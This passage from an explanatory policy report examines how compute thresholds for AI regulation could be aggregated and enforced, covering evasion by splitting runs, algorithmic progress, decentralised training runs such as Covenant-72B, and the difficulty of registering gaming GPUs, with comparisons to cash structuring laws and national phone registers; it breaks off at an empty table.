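Here the four choices are to sum by person, in dollars, over one day, with a threshold of $10,000. A customer could avoid a report by depositing $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions for that purpose. The offence is called structuring, and it applies even to money earned honestly.

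A compute law could include a general ban on evasion, so that regulators wouldn't need an aggregation rule that anticipated every trick. The proposed treaty would forbid governments from breaking up clusters to escape its definition, or rotating small stocks of chips between sites to defeat monitoring. US export regulations already ban any action taken with intent to evade them.

Proving intent would be harder than it is with cash. Companies have good reasons to divide their computing between sites, including electricity supply, reliability and nearness to customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves listed companies from the rest. A company that followed this advice might only want to make its records easier to keep. Investigators would need evidence such as an internal message or a sudden reorganisation that left totals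 just below the limit.

As in banking, a central office has to do the adding up. A bank sees only its own customers, but its reports go to one office in the US Treasury, which can combine them with reports from other banks. There is no such office for cloud companies. Ansari warns that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several. Ansari also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal limit.

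Such warnings would be most useful if they went to a central body. Suppose a developer buys 40% of the limit from each of three cloud companies. If the companies reported only customers who reached the full limit, none would report this developer. If they reported customers who reached 25% of it, all three would, and the central body could add up the purchases to 120%. It would have to know that the three accounts belonged to the same developer, and it would receive many reports about customers of no interest. Cryptography might let it calculate the total without seeing every customer's figures.

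### What should follow, and for whom?

The mildest consequence of passing a trigger is having to file a notice, as the diffusion rule required of buyers who reached their yearly limit. Registration is more demanding because the owner has to keep the entry up to date. Regulators could go further by demanding a report on a model's risks, inspecting a site, or requiring a licence before the work begins, and the strictest consequence is a ban.

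These differences matter most to lawful users with a lot of hardware. Suppose a university has 512 H100s, shared by many research groups. Its largest AI job uses 64 of them for 30 days at 40% utilisation, or about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A hypothetical film-rendering company has GPUs with the capacity of 1,000 H100s but trains no AI models.

| Trigger | University | Rendering company |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP for one model (EU) | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |
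| 10^22 FLOP for one training run (Scher and colleagues) | Largest job needs approval | Nothing follows |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster (Scher and colleagues) | Registration and monitoring | Registration and monitoring |
| 10^25 FLOP of capacity in a year (invented) | Over the limit, at 1.6 × 10^25 | Over the limit, at 3.1 × 10^25 |

The invented trigger in the last row counts both as if they had used every chip on a single job for a whole year. Nothing they actually did comes near the EU's threshold. If passing the trigger meant needing a licence, hundreds of ordinary research projects would have to wait for official approval because of what the university's machines could have done together.

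The treaty would also require the university to hand over its code and give inspectors access to its training data before starting its month-long job. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the job in writing, on site. Scher and colleagues allow exemptions for work such as medical technology and safety testing, which would cover some of the university's projects. They acknowledge that their plan gives up some benefits of AI, but consider it worthwhile because they think the alternative could lead to human extinction. A government with more modest aims would have little reason to impose these requirements on a university.

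For such a government, capacity alone should probably trigger only registration and occasional checks that the chips are at their recorded locations. Approval and inspections of the work itself make more sense when there is evidence of a large training run, such as cloud records showing that one customer used thousands of chips together for months.

The rendering company could reasonably ask for an exemption, as banks may exempt listed companies and public bodies from some cash reports. But its chips could switch from rendering films to training a model overnight, so the exemption should apply to the work rather than to the company. The November rule, for example, requires no licence for computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, provided the company files a report. Rendering is not among the few uses exempted this way. If the company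 were in Canada and used 758 H100s to make a film for a Chinese studio, a chip supplier that knew about the arrangement would need a licence.

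## How well would a total pick out the computing that matters?

The university and the rendering company are invented, but harmless projects with large totals do exist. Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate the movement of proteins for drug research. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), it peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. At that speed it could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold for an AI model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that the project's speed doesn't carry over directly to AI, because training a model is a very different kind of work. A regulator who only added up rated speeds wouldn't see that difference.

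Most AI chips aren't used to build the most capable models either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of them at the end of 2025 that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 39% of the 15.7 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

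Even at these companies, the final training run for a new model uses a small part of their computing. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 2.2 million. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s would perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, over 40 times the largest known training run. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and running models for users. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*.

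A capacity total is therefore a reasonable way to find the few companies that could build such a model, but it does little to show whether they are building one. Counting only the final training run is too narrow, because it leaves out the experiments from which the developer learned how to train well. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements other companies had found through experiments.

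### Getting the same ability from less computing

Researchers use the term "effective compute" to describe the effect of better training methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method is twice as efficient, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP produces a model as capable as one that would have needed 10^25 FLOP before.

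Estimates of the speed of this progress vary a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, quotes Epoch AI's finding that the compute required halves about every eight months, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets much higher figures by looking at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work.)

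| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | What took 10^25 FLOP needs, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Amodei | 4 times | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

The 60 depends on subjective weights, so it deserves less trust than the others. MIRI's method also includes every route to the same test score, including copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model's total leaves out the computing that went into the large one, so the small model can look much less capable than it is. Ansari points out that regulators who can't check a declared total can't check for distillation or fine-tuning either.

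Training after the main run also takes little computing. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on another 14.8 billion. The fine-tuning made the model competitive with similar chat models and added little more than 1% to the computing already done.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Model counts* projects that, if the trend continues, about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Grok 3 was the first to pass that level, in February 2025.

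Whether a regulator should raise or lower the limit over time depends on what it is worried about. If it is worried about the most capable models at the time, because nobody yet knows what they can do, it can raise the limit as more capable models appear. If it is worried about one particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, it has to lower the limit every year. A regulator can use a total to decide which models to test first, but only tests can show whether a model has a dangerous ability.

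### Computing spent on running models

A total of computing capacity covers the running of finished models, which limits on training compute don't. Someone with a capable model and 100,000 chips can run far more copies of it than someone with 100 chips, and that matters if the copies are searching for security flaws or doing AI research.

The usual units are a poor measure of the capacity to run AI models, which depends heavily on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI's index of the world's capacity to run AI agents, which accounts for these factors, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A regulator counting H100-equivalents would have missed much of that growth. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms also make running a model of a given ability about three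 times as efficient every year. The memory fields in a compute passport would help account for the hardware, but nothing in the record would show that better software lets the same chips do more.

Demand for running models is also rising quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while supply grows three- to fourfold. A very large total may increasingly reflect a popular product.

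Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from running a model. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve models' reasoning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training favours the better ones. Making the attempts means running the model, and this takes more GPU-hours than the backward pass that follows because the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. In INTELLECT-2, a project by the startup Prime Intellect, the computers making attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model. An auditor who classifies GPU-hours as either "training" or "answering questions" could misclassify most of such a job.

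### Training in many places

Kryś and colleagues distinguish "distributed" from "decentralised" training, though the terms are often used interchangeably. In distributed training, one developer coordinates a run across several distant sites, while in decentralised training, many people contribute their own hardware and nobody is in charge. Both use largely the same algorithms.

Large companies turn to distributed training mainly to get enough electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a hypothetical training run drawing 10 gigawatts from a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. (Despite the title, this is distributed training as Kryś and colleagues define it.) Distributed training poses no new problem for a compute passport as long as the aggregation rule adds up the computing power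 across a company's sites.

Decentralised training is more awkward, and most of the effects on governance that Kryś and colleagues list come from it:

- More people could build capable models, possibly using consumer GPUs.
- Authorities would find it harder to shut a model down, since a network without an operator has no obvious person to order to stop.
- Developers could more easily split a run between cloud companies to stay below reporting limits. This applies to distributed training too.
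- A run without a large data centre would be harder to detect.

Kryś and colleagues also list benefits of decentralisation, though they take no position on whether it is good overall. People could let a model learn from private data, such as car telemetry, without handing the data over to a company. The data could stay in its own country, which might make international projects easier. Cheap models owned by their contributors could also keep a handful of companies from holding too much power.

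The technical difficulty in training one model on scattered chips is communication. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that chips training a model together normally update each other several times a second. Epoch AI calculates that each update of a 671-billion-parameter model would take about eight days over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits per second. The model needs about 235,000 updates, so training it this way would take around 5,000 years.

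Lidin and colleagues got round this in two ways. Each group of GPUs trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps before sharing anything. It then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 14 bits for each, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. Sending every change at the usual 32 bits would have taken

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

times as much data. For a model with 72 billion parameters, this shrinks an update from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

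### Decentralised runs so far

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest published run of this kind whose computing can be calculated. The table also includes Pluralis-8B, a later and smaller run described in *Agora* (2026). The total for Pluralis-8B was measured, while those for Covenant-72B and Consilience were calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Who could contribute |
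|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Anyone with suitable GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | Anyone, after an initial phase |

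0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes the record. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, but it gave no FLOP figure, and the number of parameters doesn't show how long the training lasted.

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as training Covenant-72B. The gap between Covenant-72B and the largest training run is probably wider. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an unofficial estimate on the forum LessWrong, puts a newer run, probably for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would be about 2,700 times as much as Covenant-72B's.

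Covenant-72B is close in quality to Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, against Llama's 65.6%, but did worse on some tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues used just over half as much computing as Meta, so better methods or data must have made up for some of the difference.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that continued, these runs would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years, around mid-2031. The figures in the table show slower growth recently, with the record rising only eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026. Epoch AI doubts that these projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, though it thinks their networks could grow between 30- and 3,000-fold.

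However, a developer does not need to recruit volunteers. Rahman (2026) finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could spread large training runs over hardware not covered by rules aimed only at big clusters, and that countermeasures such as tracking chips would help.

### Is it just distributed computing?

Milton Mueller, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller argues that "artificial intelligence" is a loose name for many uses of machine learning, not a single technology, and that all these uses rest on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. ("Distributed" here means spread across the world's connected computers, a much broader sense than Kryś and colleagues use.) Mueller compares five proposals for governing AI with this system and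 concludes that they would require control of all four parts, so governing AI would mean "total control of distributed computing". Mueller would rather regulate particular applications.

Mueller makes an earlier version of the argument in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), which mentions controls on semiconductors and other devices and warns of harm to free expression, competition and innovation. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) applies the argument to proposals to pause AI development. It argues that rival governments wouldn't trust each other enough to stop or to open their hardware to inspection, and that a pause that did work would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide". It accepts that better verification methods might help, but sees getting rival states to commit to them as the hard part.

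This overstates the situation at today's frontier. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a regulator can ask them for records without involving people's personal laptops. Recording who holds a chip is also very different from controlling what they do with it. And rules on applications take effect late if the worry is what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has chosen an application for it.

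But Mueller's objection becomes stronger as better algorithms push limits down. The previous section's formula gave a registration trigger of 160 H100s for a regulator enforcing the EU's threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the regulator would have to lower the trigger to about 18 H100s after two years and 2 after four to keep catching equally capable models. At MIRI's median rate, the trigger would be less than one H100 after two years. The regulator would end up registering small businesses and hobbyists, which is much closer to what Mueller fears.

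### More places, more chips

One reply to the objection is that spreading a run out doesn't make it smaller. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new algorithms change how developers can use compute, but don't reduce the amount they need. In fact, they usually need more. Epoch AI reports that, with one common method, going from one group of chips to eight costs as much performance as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run over *N* groups needs

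1.5^(log₈ *N*)

times as much computing. This comes to 2.25 times for 64 groups and about 6 times for 10,000. There are delays as well. During INTELLECT-1, the chips worked for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so they were waiting about 16% of the time.

A developer who could have used 1,000 chips at one site would therefore need around 2,250 chips spread across 64 sites to finish in the same time. Inspectors looking for large buildings might find none of these sites. But there would be more than twice as many purchases for a chip register to record, so tracking chips becomes more useful as clusters become harder to find. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the formula extrapolates very far from results with eight groups, and Covenant-72B's scores suggest that newer methods may lose less efficiency.

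The reply also works only if the register misses very little. A register that covered 99% of 15 million H100-equivalents would leave out 150,000. At 40% utilisation, these could match the largest known training run in a little over three months, or in about seven months if they were spread over 64 places. Gathering that many unregistered chips would be very difficult, but a run at the EU's threshold would need only a small fraction of them.

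Older chips would probably be the largest gap in the total. A register that starts with new sales would leave out chips already in use, and Epoch AI notes that developers can adapt decentralised methods to reuse older hardware. If the world's capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up only about 6% of the total in three years. But they would still amount to about 15 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had broken or been scrapped. Makers' sales records could show where these chips first went, and their current holders would have to report the rest.

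Even a complete register would help much less with decentralised training. It would list every GPU used to train Covenant-72B under the right owner, but nothing would look unusual, because the contributors had simply bought hardware and lent it to a project. 0G Labs counted 70 contributors, and Lidin and colleagues expected each to bring at least eight B200s. If all 70 had taken part at once with eight each, they would have had about 1,280 H100-equivalents in total, but only about 18 each. A regulator would have to know about the project to add them together. That was easy with Covenant-72B, because its organisers recruited in public, chose which contributions to accept, and passed the updates through one commercial storage company, Cloudflare.

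## Could consumer hardware be covered?

Covenant-72B's contributors used data-centre GPUs, but a gaming card does the same kind of arithmetic, and anyone can buy one in a shop. Many laptops and phones now also have circuits for running small AI models. A register of all these devices would be many times longer than one of data-centre chips, and most of the devices on it would belong to people who use them to play games.

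### How much there is

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, counts shipments of desktop graphics cards every quarter. Its *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* gives 11.5 million for the last quarter of 2025. *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* gives 11.8 million for the next quarter but calls that a slight fall, so the firm had probably revised the earlier figure upwards. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026. Memory prices then reduced sales, and eTeknix's *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly* gives 11.2 million for the third quarter. The four quarters add up to about 47 million cards.

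Nvidia also shipped about 6.1 million GPUs for laptops and compact PCs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. At that rate, laptops would bring the yearly total to around 70 million. Most PCs have only a small GPU inside the main processor. A register that included those would have had to add 72.8 million GPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, based on figures in IT之家's *JPR 数据：全球 PC GPU 出货量 2026Q3 环比下降 3.6%、同比下降 5.0%*. Peddie, in *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter*, expected nearly 3 billion GPUs to be in use by the end of 2029.

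Those small GPUs add little computing power, and so do the AI circuits in new laptops. To carry Microsoft's "Copilot+" label, a PC needs a processor that can do at least 40 trillion AI operations per second, usually on 8-bit numbers. The H100 does about 50 times as many, so it would take around 800 such laptops to match 16 H100s.

Gaming cards, by contrast, may hold a large share of the world's AI computing power, though estimating that share takes some guesswork. Epoch AI's count of more than 15 million H100-equivalents covers only AI accelerators. Peddie expects 193 million desktop cards to be in use by the end of 2030. The RTX 3060, a popular mid-range card from 2021, performs about 51 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 180 million cards are in use now and they average that speed, together they have about 9 million H100-equivalents, over a third of the combined total.

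Excluding gaming cards would leave out a lot of computing power, but their share is probably falling fast. Jon Peddie Research forecasts sales of only 33.6 million cards in 2028, while shipments of data-centre GPU boards rose 29% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *JPR 报告 2026Q3 全球桌面独显出货量*. If the capacity of AI accelerators keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and that of gaming cards stays the same, gaming cards will have about 3% of the total in three years. They are also scattered across millions of homes, usually one to a machine.

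### How many gaming cards would matter?

Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, can perform about 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The number needed to match 16 H100s, the lowest trigger in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, is

16 × 990 / 419 ≈ 37.8,

or 38 cards. The treaty's memory limit gives almost the same answer. Each card has 32 gigabytes, so 41 cards would pass 1,280 gigabytes.

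The card reaches that speed only when it adds up its results in 16-bit numbers. During training, developers usually keep these sums in 32-bit numbers to avoid rounding errors, and in that mode the RTX 5090 runs at half speed. The H100 doesn't slow down, so it would then take 76 RTX 5090s to match 16 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, the time needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is

10^25 / (419 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.6 million s) ≈ 1,900 card-years,

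or about 3,800 card-years at the slower speed. Volunteers who lent their cards for eight hours a night would have to number between 5,700 and 11,300 to finish in a year. Even that is optimistic, because 40% is a figure for chips with fast links between them.

A cluster of 38 cards would draw about 22 kilowatts, not counting the computers around them or the cooling. That is roughly what 18 average American homes use. It would be hard to run in a flat, but it would fit in a small workshop.

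High-end gaming cards have lost much of their price advantage over data-centre GPUs. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimated that they offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. Lautier reports in *RTX 5090 : les États-Unis traquent la contrebande de GPU* that the RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025 and now sells for $6,000 to $11,000. Thirty-eight cards cost about $76,000 at the launch price and would cost $228,000 to $418,000 today, compared with about $500,000 for sixteen H100s in 2025.

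### Could somebody stockpile them?

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort by Chinese organisations to collect as many gaming cards as possible could gather hundreds of thousands, or even millions, over ten years, and that better enforcement could cut the number by about two-thirds. The stockpile would probably have a fifth or less of the computing power that China was likely to get from its own AI chips. Gaming cards also lose speed when they work together. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035.

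The forecasts predate GPT-5, so the sizes matter less now than the reasoning. A million RTX 5090s would have the arithmetic speed of about 420,000 H100s, or 60% of the New Carlisle site. They would make up only about 2% of a year's card sales, but a much larger share of that model's sales.

So far, smugglers have been able to get computing power more easily from data-centre chips than from gaming cards. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of AI chips reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, equals the computing power of about 1.6 million RTX 5090s. Gaming cards look more like a fallback, but they would become more attractive if a passport made data-centre chips harder to smuggle.

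### A form at the checkout

In October 2026, the American electronics chain Micro Center began collecting some of the information a compute passport would need. Morales (2026), in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, reported that it was asking RTX 5090 buyers for photo identification, the place where they would install the card, and a signed promise that the card would stay in the United States. The first report came from a customer in Tustin, California, who had bought a complete PC with the card inside. TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* mentions a second report from Columbus, Ohio, and says another retailer, Central Computers, seems to do something similar.

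The form also asks for the buyer's contact details, who will actually use the card and what for, according to Hardwareluxx's *Micro Center lässt RTX-5090-Käufer eine Erklärung unterschreiben*. Buyers must confirm that they aren't acting for someone else. The only penalty on the form is that Micro Center may refuse or reverse the sale, but prosecutors could use a signed declaration as evidence of a false statement if the card turned up in a smuggling case.

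No law appears to require the form. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) traces it to federal guidance on diversion, the resale of hardware to buyers who aren't allowed to have it. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the export-control office BIS, advises sellers to collect almost everything on the form, including the installation address. Micro Center also scans photo ID, which BIS doesn't mention, and has buyers promise never to export the card, while BIS suggests only a promise to follow the export rules.

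The guidance is also much less strict about individuals than the form is. BIS tells sellers to be suspicious of a customer who gives only a home address only when the order is for more chips than one person would plausibly use. Somebody buying one card for a gaming PC wouldn't raise that suspicion.

The form records the user, the location and the purpose, which are the hardest fields in a compute passport to fill in. But Morales reports that it has no serial number, so nothing on it ties the promise to a particular card. Hardwareluxx suggests that investigators could trace an exported card by its serial number, but this would work only if the shop had recorded the number elsewhere, such as on the receipt. The form also stays with the shop, and nobody updates it when the buyer moves or sells the card.

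Micro Center also limits purchases, though accounts of the limit differ. The Russian-language *GeForce RTX 5090 в США начали продавать по паспорту* (2026) gives a limit of one card per person every 30 days, while TechRadar repeats a claim from Reddit that customers can only ever buy one. Under the 30-day limit, one person would need just over three years to collect 38 cards, but a group of 38 people could buy that many in an afternoon.

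The form might stop a tourist from taking a card home to resell, since TechRadar points out that a visitor would have trouble giving a US address that matched an ID. It is unlikely to hinder organised smugglers, and Lautier doubts that people who ship GPUs by the container will go to Tustin to fill in a form. Hardwareluxx reports that US prosecutors charged Greg Lui in October with sending about $300 million of Nvidia hardware, including RTX 4090s and 5090s, to China through Malaysia and Singapore. That much money would buy 50,000 RTX 5090s at $6,000 each.

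### After the sale

A register of gaming cards would start to become inaccurate with the first private resale. Companies that sell chips to each other have accountants and some reason to keep records, but a student who sells an old card for cash has no such reason, and neither does the buyer. Morales relays anecdotal accounts of people buying up used cards this way. Car registration works despite private sales because cars need number plates on public roads, where the police can spot one with no valid registration. The police have no similar way to spot an unregistered graphics card, because it sits inside a computer in someone's home.

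Out-of-date entries would spoil the random inspections that work so well for data centres. Suppose a register lists the 47 million desktop cards sold in one year, smugglers have taken 100,000 of them, and a fifth of all entries are out of date because people have sold, given away or thrown out their cards. Inspectors would find about 94 innocent mismatches for every smuggled card, and checking more cards would not change that ratio.

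Remote checks would work no better. A card that somebody uses for two hours a day can't reply during the other 22, and its owner might keep the computer off the internet altogether. A missed reply is unusual enough in a data centre to justify a visit, but a gaming PC would miss most checks in normal use.

Repairs and modifications make the record even harder to follow. Lautier describes buyers who take the graphics card out of a complete PC and send it abroad, leaving a computer that an inspector would still find at the right address. Sözcü's *Bu bilgisayar parçaları artık kimlik kontrolüyle satılacak* mentions smugglers who took cards apart and carried the GPU and memory separately. News reports cited by IAPS describe Chinese workshops that fit gaming cards with larger memory chips or rebuild them to fit in servers. A serial number on the card does little to trace a GPU that has been moved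 to another card.

A regulator could get the fixed facts about the GPUs in desktop graphics cards from three designers, although many other companies, such as Asus and MSI, build the finished cards and put their own serial numbers on them. Nvidia had around 90% of the market for these cards in the second quarter of 2026, AMD about 8% and Intel the rest, according to Tom's Hardware. Getting the name of each holder would be harder, because it would mean dealing with thousands of shops and millions of private sellers.

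Recalling the cards people already own would probably be impractical, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG study. As long as millions of unregistered cards are for sale second-hand, restrictions on new ones will do little to delay someone with bad intentions.

### Devices that can identify themselves

Most recent PCs have a security component called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), either as a separate chip or inside the main processor. Microsoft has required one for Windows 11 since 2021. A TPM holds secret keys and can sign measurements of the software that starts the computer, much as a data-centre GPU does in attestation. But it identifies the computer, not the graphics card in it, so an owner could remove an RTX 5090 without changing the identity the TPM gives. Owners can also switch the TPM off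 on many PCs.

Phones are better equipped. Each has a 15-digit number called an IMEI, which it gives to the mobile network when it connects. Many also have a protected area that holds cryptographic keys, which let an app, such as a bank's, check that it is running on a genuine phone with unaltered software.

Gaming cards have the weakest identities of the three. Software can read a number that identifies the GPU, but whoever controls the software can report a different number. NVIDIA offers attestation in Fleet Intelligence only for data-centre GPUs, which excludes the RTX 5090 even though it belongs to the Blackwell generation. Tee and Happel tested their fingerprints only on H200s, but the method might also identify gaming cards without a key. Phones are the consumer devices that can best prove which device they are, but a regulator of AI training has the least reason to track them.

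### What phone registers achieved

Pakistan and India both run national registers of phones, which show that a government can keep records on very large numbers of consumer devices if it can attach consequences to those records.

Pakistan's system became fully operational in 2019. When a phone connects, the network operator checks its IMEI against the register, and an unregistered phone eventually loses service. Travellers who bring a phone into the country have 60 days to register it and pay any duty. The government let people keep unregistered phones already in use by tying each one to its owner's existing number. Legal imports rose from about 17 million phones in 2018 to 28 million in 2019, which suggests the register drew a lot of trade away from smugglers. The register also created a market for "patched" phones, whose sellers rewrite the IMEI to get round the block.

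India extended its register to the whole country in 2023, mainly to deal with theft. By late 2025, authorities had blocked more than four million lost or stolen phones and traced over two million. From the start of 2023, manufacturers also had to register the IMEI of every phone they made in India before selling it. Duplicate IMEIs had been a weakness. In 2020, police in the city of Meerut found about 13,500 phones using the same one.

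These registers work because a phone is not much use without a network, and a country has only a few network operators. Operators can cut off unregistered phones, which gives owners a strong reason to register. A GPU needs only electricity, and a cluster can train a model without any outside connection. Even when a computer is online, its internet provider can't see which graphics card it contains. Nvidia could require a registration number to download new drivers, but the old drivers would keep working. Even though operators could cut off phones, Pakistan didn't try to force existing ones through full registration.

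### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to stop owners from using gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. In early 2021, miners were buying so many cards that gamers couldn't find any in the shops. That February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another, which was supposed to prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

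Within weeks, Nvidia released a test driver that omitted the limiter by mistake. It introduced improved limiters on several cards that spring. By August, one mining program could run limited cards at about 70% of their full mining speed, and in May 2022 miners reached full speed again. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers soon afterwards.

So a company that controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver kept determined owners from bypassing its mining limit for about 15 months. Detecting Ethereum mining was also easier than recognising AI training, since mining repeats one well-known calculation and training takes many forms. A meter or limiter that depended on a gaming card's driver would probably do no better. Fixed limits in the hardware are more promising. The RTX 5090 D V2, a version of Nvidia's top card for China, has 24 gigabytes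 of memory and a narrower connection to it, and an owner can't restore the missing parts by changing the software.

### Leaving most people out

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers exempting powerful consumer GPUs, registering them or banning their sale. It favours an exemption, provided that governments stop anyone from stockpiling the cards and make some effort to limit their use in large clusters. It argues that intelligence agencies and inspectors would soon notice a state or a large company using them on a large scale. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft US bill on AI chips that also explicitly excludes consumer hardware.

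The study also considers it unlikely that anyone will ever use large numbers of home computers to train a model that is very powerful by the standards of the day. Covenant-72B doesn't contradict this, because its contributors used data-centre GPUs and it was years behind the best models. The exemption would still leave small jobs uncovered. At 40% utilisation, 38 RTX 5090s could in principle repeat Covenant-72B's fine-tuning in about 12 days, and somebody could use the same cards to remove the safeguards from a capable model. The study argues that such people couldn't get hold of a powerful model if flexHEG devices kept it secure, but this doesn't apply to models that developers publish for anyone to download.

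A second approach is to exempt small clusters whatever hardware they use. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could be free to run in any cluster too small to be dangerous, since anyone with bad intentions could get that much computing elsewhere. The devices would have to confirm that the cluster was small and that its connection to the outside world was slow, or an owner could join many exempt clusters into one large one. Gaming cards have no guarantee processor, so they couldn't confirm either condition. The connection limit is also becoming harder to set. Covenant-72B's compressed updates were about 2 gigabytes, which a typical home connection could upload in under five minutes, so a limit tight enough to stop that would also slow ordinary uses such as backing up photos.

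Recording only the fastest models would be simpler. US export rules already set a threshold at a TPP of 4,800. The RTX 5090 exceeds it at about 6,700, while the next card down, the RTX 5080, is well below it at 3,600. But an owner could match 16 H100s with 71 RTX 5080s instead of 38 RTX 5090s. At launch prices, the 5080s would cost about $71,000, slightly less than the 5090s. The owner could therefore stay off the register without spending more, although the larger number of cards would be more awkward to run. Ansari points out the same weakness in export controls, which depend on buyers being unable to get round a limit by combining slower chips.

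The remaining option is to record only bulk purchases. CNAS would exempt purchases of up to eight chips from its registry, and BIS's warning about home addresses similarly depends on quantity. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would give chipmakers an incentive to add security features. It would lower the amount of AI computing power one foreign firm can receive each year under a licence exception, but keep the higher limit for chips with those features. A government could set a similar allowance for gaming cards, with a higher limit for versions that are hard to link into large clusters.

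| What the register includes | Who has to report | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
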